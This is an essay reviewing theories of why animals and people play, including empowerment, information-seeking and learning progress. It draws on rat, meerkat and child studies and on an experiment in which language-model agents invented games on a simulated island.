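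Giving up control can also make a game more informative. If a rat has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the result carries 0.47 bits of information on average. If it gives up enough of its advantage to make the chances equal, the result carries one bit. A drive for surprise would therefore favour close contests, as would a drive for learning progress, as long as the animal was improving at something. Sharpe (2005), in *Play and social relationships in the meerkat*, found that young meerkats prefer partners well matched to them in age, size and ability. However, she found little evidence that they use play to assess themselves, which is one way they could use the information from a close contest.

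In *Mammalian play* (2001), Špinka, Newberry and Bekoff propose that play is useful because animals lose control during it, which trains them for the unexpected. An animal that has often lost its balance in play should recover better from a real fall and be less likely to panic. They argue that animals seek out such moments through self-handicapping, which means deliberately relaxing control over their movements or putting themselves at a disadvantage. In their view, fun is the emotional state that comes with switching quickly between being in control and losing it.

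This is close to a drive for empowerment over a long horizon, since the animal gives up control for a few seconds and may have more of it for life. But a juvenile cannot predict that benefit. The hypothesis is much more plausible if evolution has made brief losses of control enjoyable in themselves. The animal would then be seeking them for that enjoyment, even though they lower its empowerment at the time.

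In rats, this tendency looks like a specific adaptation. Before the juvenile period, rats mostly defend themselves on their feet. Both sexes then switch to rolling over, and males mostly switch back around puberty. According to Pellis and colleagues, other rodents don't go through these changes. In *The modulation of play fighting in rats*, rats that lost their motor cortex at ten days old didn't show the usual changes with age but could still adjust their defence to different partners.

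So an intact cortex makes a young rat give up more control in play. That is surprising if the main task of the cortex is to gain control, but not if losing control temporarily helps the rat learn. Cannell's suggestion that genes change the balance between curiosity and control with age might explain the timing. If so, juvenile rats should also give up control for information when they aren't playing. If they do so only when wrestling, a specific drive would explain this better.

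### Circuits for playing and for exploring

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp proposed that mammals are born with several emotional systems, including separate systems for seeking and play. The seeking system includes neurons that carry dopamine from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens and part of the prefrontal cortex. When experimenters stimulate this system electrically, rats explore frantically and investigate whatever is new. Panksepp called it "a goad without a goal" because it makes an animal search before the animal has found anything to pursue.

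This is some of the best evidence from the brain for one part of Cannell's proposal. A system that makes an animal explore whatever is around it, and also supports the search for food, looks much more like a general drive than a list of specific ones. The evidence doesn't show that the brain estimates the value of information, but the system could be a simpler proxy for that value.

Play seems to need more than a drive for empowerment or information. Gloveli, Simonnet and colleagues (2023), in *Play and tickling responses map to the lateral columns of the rat periaqueductal gray*, recorded from neurons in a part of the midbrain while rats played and while people tickled them. Neurons along the sides of this area became much more active during both, but less active in conditions that made the rats anxious. When the researchers switched these parts off, the rats played less normally and became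 less ticklish. The lower activity in anxious rats fits Burghardt's fifth criterion, that animals play when they are relaxed.

Other brain areas matter too. In *Dorsomedial diencephalic involvement in the juvenile play of rats*, Siviy and Panksepp damaged one part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, in one group of rats and a different part in another. Pinning fell by 33 per cent in one group and 73 per cent in the other. These figures need some caution, because in the experiments on rats without a cortex, pinning fell by half while the rats attacked as often as ever.

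The circuits for playing and exploring also overlap. *The nucleus accumbens to ventral pallidum pathway regulates social play behavior* (2026) found that juvenile rats play at normal levels only if the pathway from the nucleus accumbens to the ventral pallidum becomes less active. The pathway inhibits the ventral pallidum, which must be active for normal play. The nucleus accumbens is a core part of Panksepp's seeking system, and the researchers think both areas probably belong to a larger reward circuit. Playing and exploring probably share some reward circuitry, while other circuits determine what the animal finds rewarding.

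Touch may be one of those things. In *Oxytocin facilitates human touch-induced play behavior in rats* (2025), researchers tickled young rats for ten days, and the rats came to approach human hands and prefer the place where they had been tickled. These preferences disappeared when the researchers blocked the action of oxytocin, a signalling molecule, in part of the hypothalamus. Rats aren't born knowing that hands will tickle them, so they must have learned to value the hand, but the touch itself seems to be a reward that the brain supplies. *Effects of reduced kinematic and social play experience on affective appraisal* supports this, since rats that grew up with less play experience enjoyed tickling as much as other rats.

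These results resemble the evidence about hunger that Byrnes finds persuasive, in which a molecule acting on an old part of the brain makes an animal want something specific. They make it unlikely that rats play only because they want control and information in general, but a general drive could still work alongside a liking for playful touch and influence how rats play once they have started.

There is much less evidence about people. In *Primary Emotional Systems and Personality* (2017), Di Domenico and Ryan point out that brain research on people's intrinsic motivation has concentrated on curiosity and mastery, and that few researchers have compared exploration with social play.

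### Whether play-fighting makes better fighters

Byrnes thought it too obvious to mention that play-fighting trains animals for real fights. Cannell accepted that play has a distant benefit and offered empowerment to explain it, but whether play has that benefit is uncertain.

Sharpe tested whether play-fighting makes wild meerkats in the Kalahari Desert better at fighting later in life. Meerkats are a good test because few of them breed, and those that do usually have to win their position by fighting. She found that play-fighting didn't improve their later fighting. The animals that won the dominant breeding position had played no more often when young than the littermates they defeated, and had done no better in play-fights.

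She also tested whether play makes meerkats friendlier. In *Meerkats At Play* (2007), she described following 45 pups from eight litters, with coloured rings drawn on their tails so she could tell them apart. A pup called Mimi played twice as much as her littermate Elf but attacked other pups just as often. Favourite playmates fought over food as much as pups that rarely played together, even within ten minutes of playing. Meerkats that played more didn't babysit more, stay longer with the group or leave it with their favourite playmates.

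Meerkats spend about 3 per cent of the day playing, which uses energy they could put into growing. Play can also be dangerous, because a playing pup may be far from the burrow when an eagle appears. Sharpe, Clutton-Brock and colleagues (2002) reported in *Experimental provisioning increases play in free-ranging meerkats* that meerkats play more when they get extra food, which suggests that they don't always have enough energy to spare for it.

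Sharpe's evidence doesn't support her broad conclusion that play is unlikely to improve fighting or strengthen bonds in any mammal. She compared meerkats that played a lot with meerkats that played less, because nobody could stop wild meerkats from playing altogether. If animals learn most of what they can from play in the first few hours, further play would make little difference. In rats, an hour a day with another juvenile was enough to prevent the problems that a lack of play causes. Results also vary between species. In domestic pigs, females that had play-fought more before weaning tended to win more contests later, while males that had play-fought more tended to win fewer.

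If play-fighting doesn't make better fighters, as the null result suggests, Byrnes can't use better fighting to explain why evolution would have produced a drive for it. The result may be easier for Cannell to explain, since play could be a by-product of a general drive that is useful in other ways, but evolution would be unlikely to maintain play signals and a juvenile style of defence if play had no benefit of its own. A benefit other than fighting skill seems more likely, and Sharpe herself suggested that play promotes the growth of the cortex.

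The best evidence for such a benefit comes from rats. A young rat that lives with an adult female has plenty of company but almost no play, because adult females seldom play. As adults, rats without play experience overreact to harmless contact such as sniffing. They fail to submit to a dominant male or avoid him, so he keeps attacking them. They also have trouble coordinating their movements with a partner. *Social play experience in juvenile rats is indispensable for appropriate socio-sexual behavior* (2023) found that males without play experience became more aggressive as adults. The researchers take this as evidence against the idea that play is simple practice for fighting. They suggest that rats learn from the give and take of play, which requires them to watch a partner and adjust to what it does.

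*Play fighting and the development of the social brain* (2023) links these problems to changes in the prefrontal cortex. In earlier work, Pellis and colleagues separated the effects of playing from those of having company. In one part of the prefrontal cortex, neurons lost some of their branches, as they normally do during development, only if the rat had played. In another part, neurons grew more branches if the rat had lived with several partners, whether or not they played. Nobody has shown that these changes cause the differences in behaviour.

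There is also some evidence that play trains rats for the unexpected. Rats without play experience are more fearful in unfamiliar places and explore less of a maze with exposed arms high above the floor. After a dose of an anti-anxiety drug, they explore it as much as rats that have played, so they were apparently able to explore it before but too frightened. Pellis and colleagues suggest that play helps the prefrontal cortex restrain fear. This would give an adult more control in practice, because a frightened animal can't use many of its options. So a long-horizon version of the as-if reading still holds for rats, since a young rat that plays does roughly what an animal planning for lifelong control would do, although it can't know this.

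It is unclear how far this extends beyond laboratory rats. Wild rats play in much the same way, but their play doesn't produce the same changes in the prefrontal cortex, so complex play-fighting may have evolved for some other reason. *How Play Makes for a More Adaptable Brain* (2014) proposes that simpler playful behaviour came first, then became exaggerated and took on various uses as animals evolved. If so, a general drive to explore and control things could have led animals to start playing, and the specific rewards and signals of play could have come later.

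## Fun, games and invented goals

Young rats wrestle in much the same way in every generation, but people keep inventing new games, which they usually say they play for fun. Cannell counts fun among the things that come from seeking control. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he also calls video games "empowerment superstimuli". A superstimulus exaggerates whatever an animal's drive responds to, so it attracts the animal more than the real thing does. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, but they peck even more at a thin red rod with white bands. In Cannell's view, video games similarly exaggerate control.

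In the discussion under the essay, Byrnes replied that people want fun for its own sake. Cannell could accept that evolution made fun enjoyable in itself, but his account still implies that an activity is fun to the extent that it gives, or seems to give, people control or useful knowledge.

### Whether fun is one thing

People use the word "fun" for chess, jokes, dancing, roller coasters and Snakes and Ladders. Chess players have plenty to control and plenty to learn. In Snakes and Ladders, the dice determine every move, so players have zero empowerment over who wins, and after one game they have almost nothing left to learn. People on a roller coaster can't steer it, and people listening to a joke control nothing. If "fun" covers several different pleasures, Cannell could be right about chess but wrong about roller coasters.

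Researchers haven't agreed on a definition of playfulness either. Heimann and Roepstorff (2018), in *How Playfulness Motivates*, describe attempts to define it by the features of playful activities, by a person's character and by their frame of mind. They tested the last idea by asking 22 students to build five Lego ducks as playfully as they could, and another five without feeling playful at all. Both times, the students could copy a model or build any duck-like creature they wanted.

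Most participants managed to change how playful they felt. Based on interviews, Heimann and Roepstorff suggest that becoming playful depended on feeling free to do the task in one's own way. This feeling led people to experiment with the bricks, and the surprising results made them feel more competent and perhaps more motivated.

The students had the same bricks and the same choice of ducks in both sessions, so they had the same empowerment over the bricks. Their options therefore can't explain why only one session felt playful, but how much control they *felt* they had might. One participant said she felt driven by pressure in the session without play, and by what she wanted to build in the playful one. However, most participants asked what "not playful" meant, and the researchers told them it should feel more like work, which may have suggested the idea of pressure to them.

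### Video games as concentrated control

Video games offer control in a concentrated form. A button works immediately and the same way every time. A character can gain in an hour the strength or wealth that would take a person years, and mistakes do no lasting harm. Many games also keep adding tools, abilities and places that let the player do something new. Cannell says that most of the popular genres exploit some aspect of empowerment. Similarly, he thinks mirrors in virtual reality come close to being superstimuli for some people. A mirror immediately shows a person the effect of every movement.

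However, video games could satisfy a drive for control only if the drive were crude and responded to quick, visible effects. A new sword gives the character more options, but the player has spent an evening getting it and can do no more in the real world than before. A person who estimated long-term control correctly would usually choose sleep or a language course instead. A crude drive fits the comparison with the gull chick, which also responds to a crude feature. But Cannell also wants this drive to guide people towards what will be useful in ten years, and a cruder drive would do that less well.

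More control doesn't always make a game more fun. One commenter who liked Cannell's essay wrote that barely winning under an extreme handicap feels far better than using a free power-up that makes the player invincible. An invincible character can survive in places where an ordinary one would die, so the power-up should increase empowerment. The commenter didn't know how many people share this preference, but anyone who has tired of a game after turning on a cheat will recognise it. Conversely, slot machines give players almost no control, yet some people find them very hard to leave.

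### Unnecessary obstacles

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his fuller definition, a game has a goal that someone could describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole in golf. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal, such as carrying the ball to the hole, and players accept the rules just because they make the activity possible.

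If Suits is right, people give up options by agreeing to play. At the start of a chess game, a player who ignored the rules could move any of the 16 white pieces to any of the 32 empty squares. That gives 512 possible positions, or 9 bits of control. The rules allow only 20 first moves, or 4.32 bits. An agent that wanted the most control over the board would ignore the rules.

Cannell's best reply is that a player gives up trivial control to gain skill. Anyone can drop a ball into a hole, so a golfer loses very little by giving up that option. Suppose a beginner has no control over her shots, which land at random in one of eight parts of the course. If practice teaches her to hit whichever part she chooses, she has 3 bits of control. She would never have learned this if the rules had let her use her hand. The reply also explains why invincibility spoils a game, since an invincible player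 has no need to improve.

But skill at golf is hardly any use away from a golf course, and someone who wanted useful control could learn carpentry instead. Empowerment can explain golf only because the formula leaves out whether control is useful. The same fault gives the prisoner with the remote control such a high score.

The hoarding objection applies here too, because the reply explains learning a game better than playing it, and many people play for decades after they have stopped improving. The reply also doesn't apply to Snakes and Ladders, which has obstacles but involves no skill.

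The rules could also add options of a different kind. Nobody can checkmate an opponent unless both players accept the rules of chess, so two people who know the rules can do something new, and they can still sweep the pieces off the board if they want to. But this too is a reason to know how to play rather than to play, because during a game the players still limit themselves to a few of the moves they could make.

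### Choosing harder games

If people play to gain skill, they should leave easy games for harder ones when they are free to choose. In *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search*, Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb (2014) let 52 adults choose which short games to play. In each game, 25 dots crossed a screen, and the player had to press a key as each dot reached a line in the middle. Faster dots made the game harder. Participants had to play at least 70 games and for at least 20 minutes, but their pay didn't depend on which games they chose or how well they did. One group chose among 7 speeds and another among 64. A third group also had 64 speeds, but could ask for a new sequence of dots at the same speed.

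All three groups moved from easier games to harder ones. In the group with 64 speeds and fixed sequences, accuracy trended down by about 23 percentage points over 70 games. Most people with 64 speeds also tried extremely fast games, in which players hit only about one dot in ten. Participants repeated a speed much more often than if they had chosen at random, especially when they had found it moderately or very difficult. When they repeated an easy speed, they tended to ask for a new sequence, but at a hard speed they tended to practise the same one again.

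The layout may have caused some of this. In the versions with 64 speeds, the slowest game was in the top left corner and the speeds increased along the rows, so people who worked through the grid as if reading a page would also have gone from easy to hard. But people who chose among seven speeds, which were in random order, also moved towards faster games, though more gradually.

A player who can hit every dot can deliberately get any of the 26 scores from 0 to 25, which amounts to 4.70 bits of control. At the fastest speeds, the player can do little more than decide whether to press the key. People who wanted the most control over their next score would therefore have stayed with the slow games. Participants moved towards harder games, which fits a drive to improve. They also tried impossible games, which doesn't fit that drive but does fit a wish to find out what was there. Baranes and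 colleagues similarly conclude that people wanted both to know the whole range of games and to get better at them.

At the end of the experiment, Baranes and colleagues asked people who had played the 64-speed version how much they had improved at five of the games. Their answers had almost no correlation with their real improvement (0.10) but a fairly strong one with their average score (0.58), and didn't predict which games they had chosen. This counts against the idea that people deliberately choose games by their learning progress. But there was little improvement to notice, and a brain might track progress that the person can't report. Ten and colleagues' players did seem to notice their progress, but they could discover a rule and improve quickly.

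Children also seem to prefer a challenge when they play for fun. In *Fun isn't easy*, Goddu, Rule and colleagues showed 37 children aged four to ten a new bowling game and asked how they would set it up. Children chose harder versions when playing for fun than when playing to win. Rule and colleagues reported the same pattern in 2023 with children aged five to ten. Wanting to win may explain part of the difference, since it gives children a reason to make the game easy. But if children enjoyed only success, they should have made it easy both times.

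Goddu and colleagues propose that children at play are looking for information about their own abilities. Suppose a girl thinks she is equally likely to be a good bowler or a poor one. A good bowler succeeds 95 per cent of the time from close up, and a poor one 90 per cent. From further back, they succeed 70 and 20 per cent of the time, respectively. One roll from close up gives her 0.007 bits of information about which kind of bowler she is, while one from further back gives 0.19 bits, nearly thirty times as much. If she stood so far away that even good bowlers nearly always missed, she would again learn almost nothing. A drive for this kind of information would therefore make moderately hard games the most fun, at least until she knew how good she was.

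### Progress, compression and goals made up on the spot

An older explanation is that easy games bore people and very hard ones frustrate them. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi used the word "flow" for the pleasant absorption people can feel when a task matches their skill. A drive for learning progress could explain this. If a player's success rate follows a logistic curve, a common S-shaped learning curve, it rises about five times as fast at 50 per cent as at 95 per cent. The drive would therefore lead people to choose games of middling difficulty, and to tire of noughts and crosses once they knew how never to lose.

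The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has a more general theory, which Cannell cites when he says that fun comes from empowerment. Schmidhuber proposes that people enjoy compression progress, which means finding a shorter way to describe what they have already observed. The reward is

reward = L_before(h) − L_after(h),

where h is everything the agent has observed so far, and L is the number of bits it needs to store h before and after it learns something. Suppose a listener hears 1,000 notes, each either high or low. Storing them one by one takes 1,000 bits. If the listener notices that the notes simply alternate, a short rule will do instead. If the rule takes 30 bits, the reward is 970. Hearing the notes again brings no further reward, because there is nothing left to discover. If the notes were random, they would take 1,000 bits however long the listener studied them, so there would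 be no reward at all.

Schmidhuber's theory can explain the fun of jokes and music much better than empowerment can, because it doesn't require the audience to control anything. A good punch line suddenly makes sense of details that had seemed unconnected. The theory therefore supports Cannell's claims about knowledge, but gives little support to his claims about control. It also doesn't easily explain why people still enjoy a favourite song after hearing it a hundred times.

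A critic in the discussion of *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* also argued that music has patterns a listener can compress, but a machine designed only to seek surprising compression would produce something other than music. The critic thinks Cannell makes the same mistake with control, because people want pleasant things for other reasons and a theorist then notices that those things also happen to give people control.

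Neither kind of progress explains why people add obstacles to tasks they could do easily. In *Not Playing by the Rules* (2023), Chu and Schulz describe this puzzle as a conflict with the view that children explore rationally. They found that four- and five-year-olds took on unnecessary effort when they were playing, but acted efficiently when they just needed to get something done. In an earlier review, *Play, Curiosity, and Cognition* (2020), they suggested that inventing a problem could be useful because it narrows the endless range of things a person could think about or try.

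For example, a child walking home may decide not to step on any cracks, which gives her a definite problem to solve at every step. Suppose a game offers four moves on each of ten turns, which makes about a million possible sequences. A rule that forbids two of the moves on each turn leaves only 1,024. If every sequence leads to a different result, the rule cuts the player's empowerment from 20 bits to 10. But a player who can't think through a million sequences might well do better choosing among 1,024.

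This explains rules better than Cannell's account does, because it makes the loss of options useful in itself. But it doesn't explain what the child enjoys. She probably isn't avoiding the cracks in order to think more efficiently. She may pick a goal almost arbitrarily and then enjoy getting better at reaching it, in which case learning progress would be the reward. There is also more evidence that children invent goals than that invented goals help them think. The children playing Crafter who talked about goals did unlock more achievements, but there were only ten of them.

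### Thirty hours on an island

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, looked for invented goals in agents built on language models. They gave 13 agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a simulated body on an island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received text descriptions of the island and could move, jump, and pick up, place and throw things. Each run started with the single word "Begin". When an agent stopped, a program told it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Every hour for thirty hours, the program restored the island and restarted the agent with only the notes and programs it had saved.

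The agents climbed hills, built towers, tested how objects moved and arranged cubes into pictures. They also made up games. One agent used the ring as a basketball hoop and set up cubes as bowling pins. Another hopped around a circle of eight cubes under the rule that it must not touch the ground, which is the kind of unnecessary obstacle Suits described.

A third agent recorded fifty rounds of juggling two cubes, then noticed that all fifty together had taken only 2.4 seconds. A single proper throw takes about 2.6 seconds to come down, so the agent had mostly been grabbing the cubes again as soon as it let go. It cancelled its record and started again under stricter rules.

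Cloos and colleagues then gave each agent an hour on each of four tasks and compared the results with those of 13 newcomers that had the same model but no notes.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the highest hill | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
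| Throw a block onto the highest hill from the ground | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar | Similar |

The underlying model didn't change during the experiment, so the agents' advantage had to come from what they had saved. Cloos and colleagues checked this by deleting parts of the notes. The island had enough cubes for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard produced more cubes. After the researchers removed every mention of this from one agent's notes, it built two towers on average instead of six, and its scores on the other tasks didn't change. Six agents had also discovered that a block flies much higher when thrown mid-jump, which the researchers hadn't known. Without its notes on this, one agent took 19 minutes instead of one to get a block onto the highest hill.

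The notes could also do harm. One agent wrote that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted that note. Another recorded as a verified fact that jumping was useless for climbing. It spent most of its thirty hours arranging cubes into butterflies, boats and other figures, and never got onto a raised platform.

This is good evidence that something like play can teach an agent useful things, even if nobody has told it what it will need. It doesn't show that play is the best way to learn, because the comparison was with newcomers who had spent no time on the island. To find out whether play adds anything, the researchers would need to compare it with thirty hours of random actions or of practice at set tasks. The games themselves may have contributed little, because the most useful discoveries came from testing the rock and the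 throws.

The experiment provides much less evidence about why the agents played. Their instructions included a file that read "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." Because this could have prompted the play, Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the file and with a much shorter prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. But agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of things, even with the full instructions. The tendency to play therefore seems to depend more on the model than on the file or the island.

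A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including descriptions of bowling, juggling and people who make up challenges for themselves. The agents may have played because a curious character on an island would do so in a story. Cloos and colleagues reply that copying remembered examples can't be the whole explanation, because the agents learned new facts about an unfamiliar place. That is a good reply to the charge that the agents learned nothing, but it doesn't show where an agent got the wish to bowl. The agent could have taken the idea from human writing and still discovered for itself how the rock rolls.

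The activities don't point to a single drive either. Learning to climb gave the agents more control, and testing throws gave them information. Laying out a different constellation each hour with the same twelve cubes gave them little of either, but it is consistent with both invented goals and imitation. The researchers don't claim to have identified the mechanism, and they relied on Claude models to label the activities and pick out the playful episodes.

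A better test would use agents that had never read about games. Researchers could train some to seek control, others to seek learning progress and others to seek compression progress, then leave them all on the same island. If the agents trained only to seek control started hopping around a circle of cubes without touching the ground, that would be much better evidence for Cannell's account of fun.
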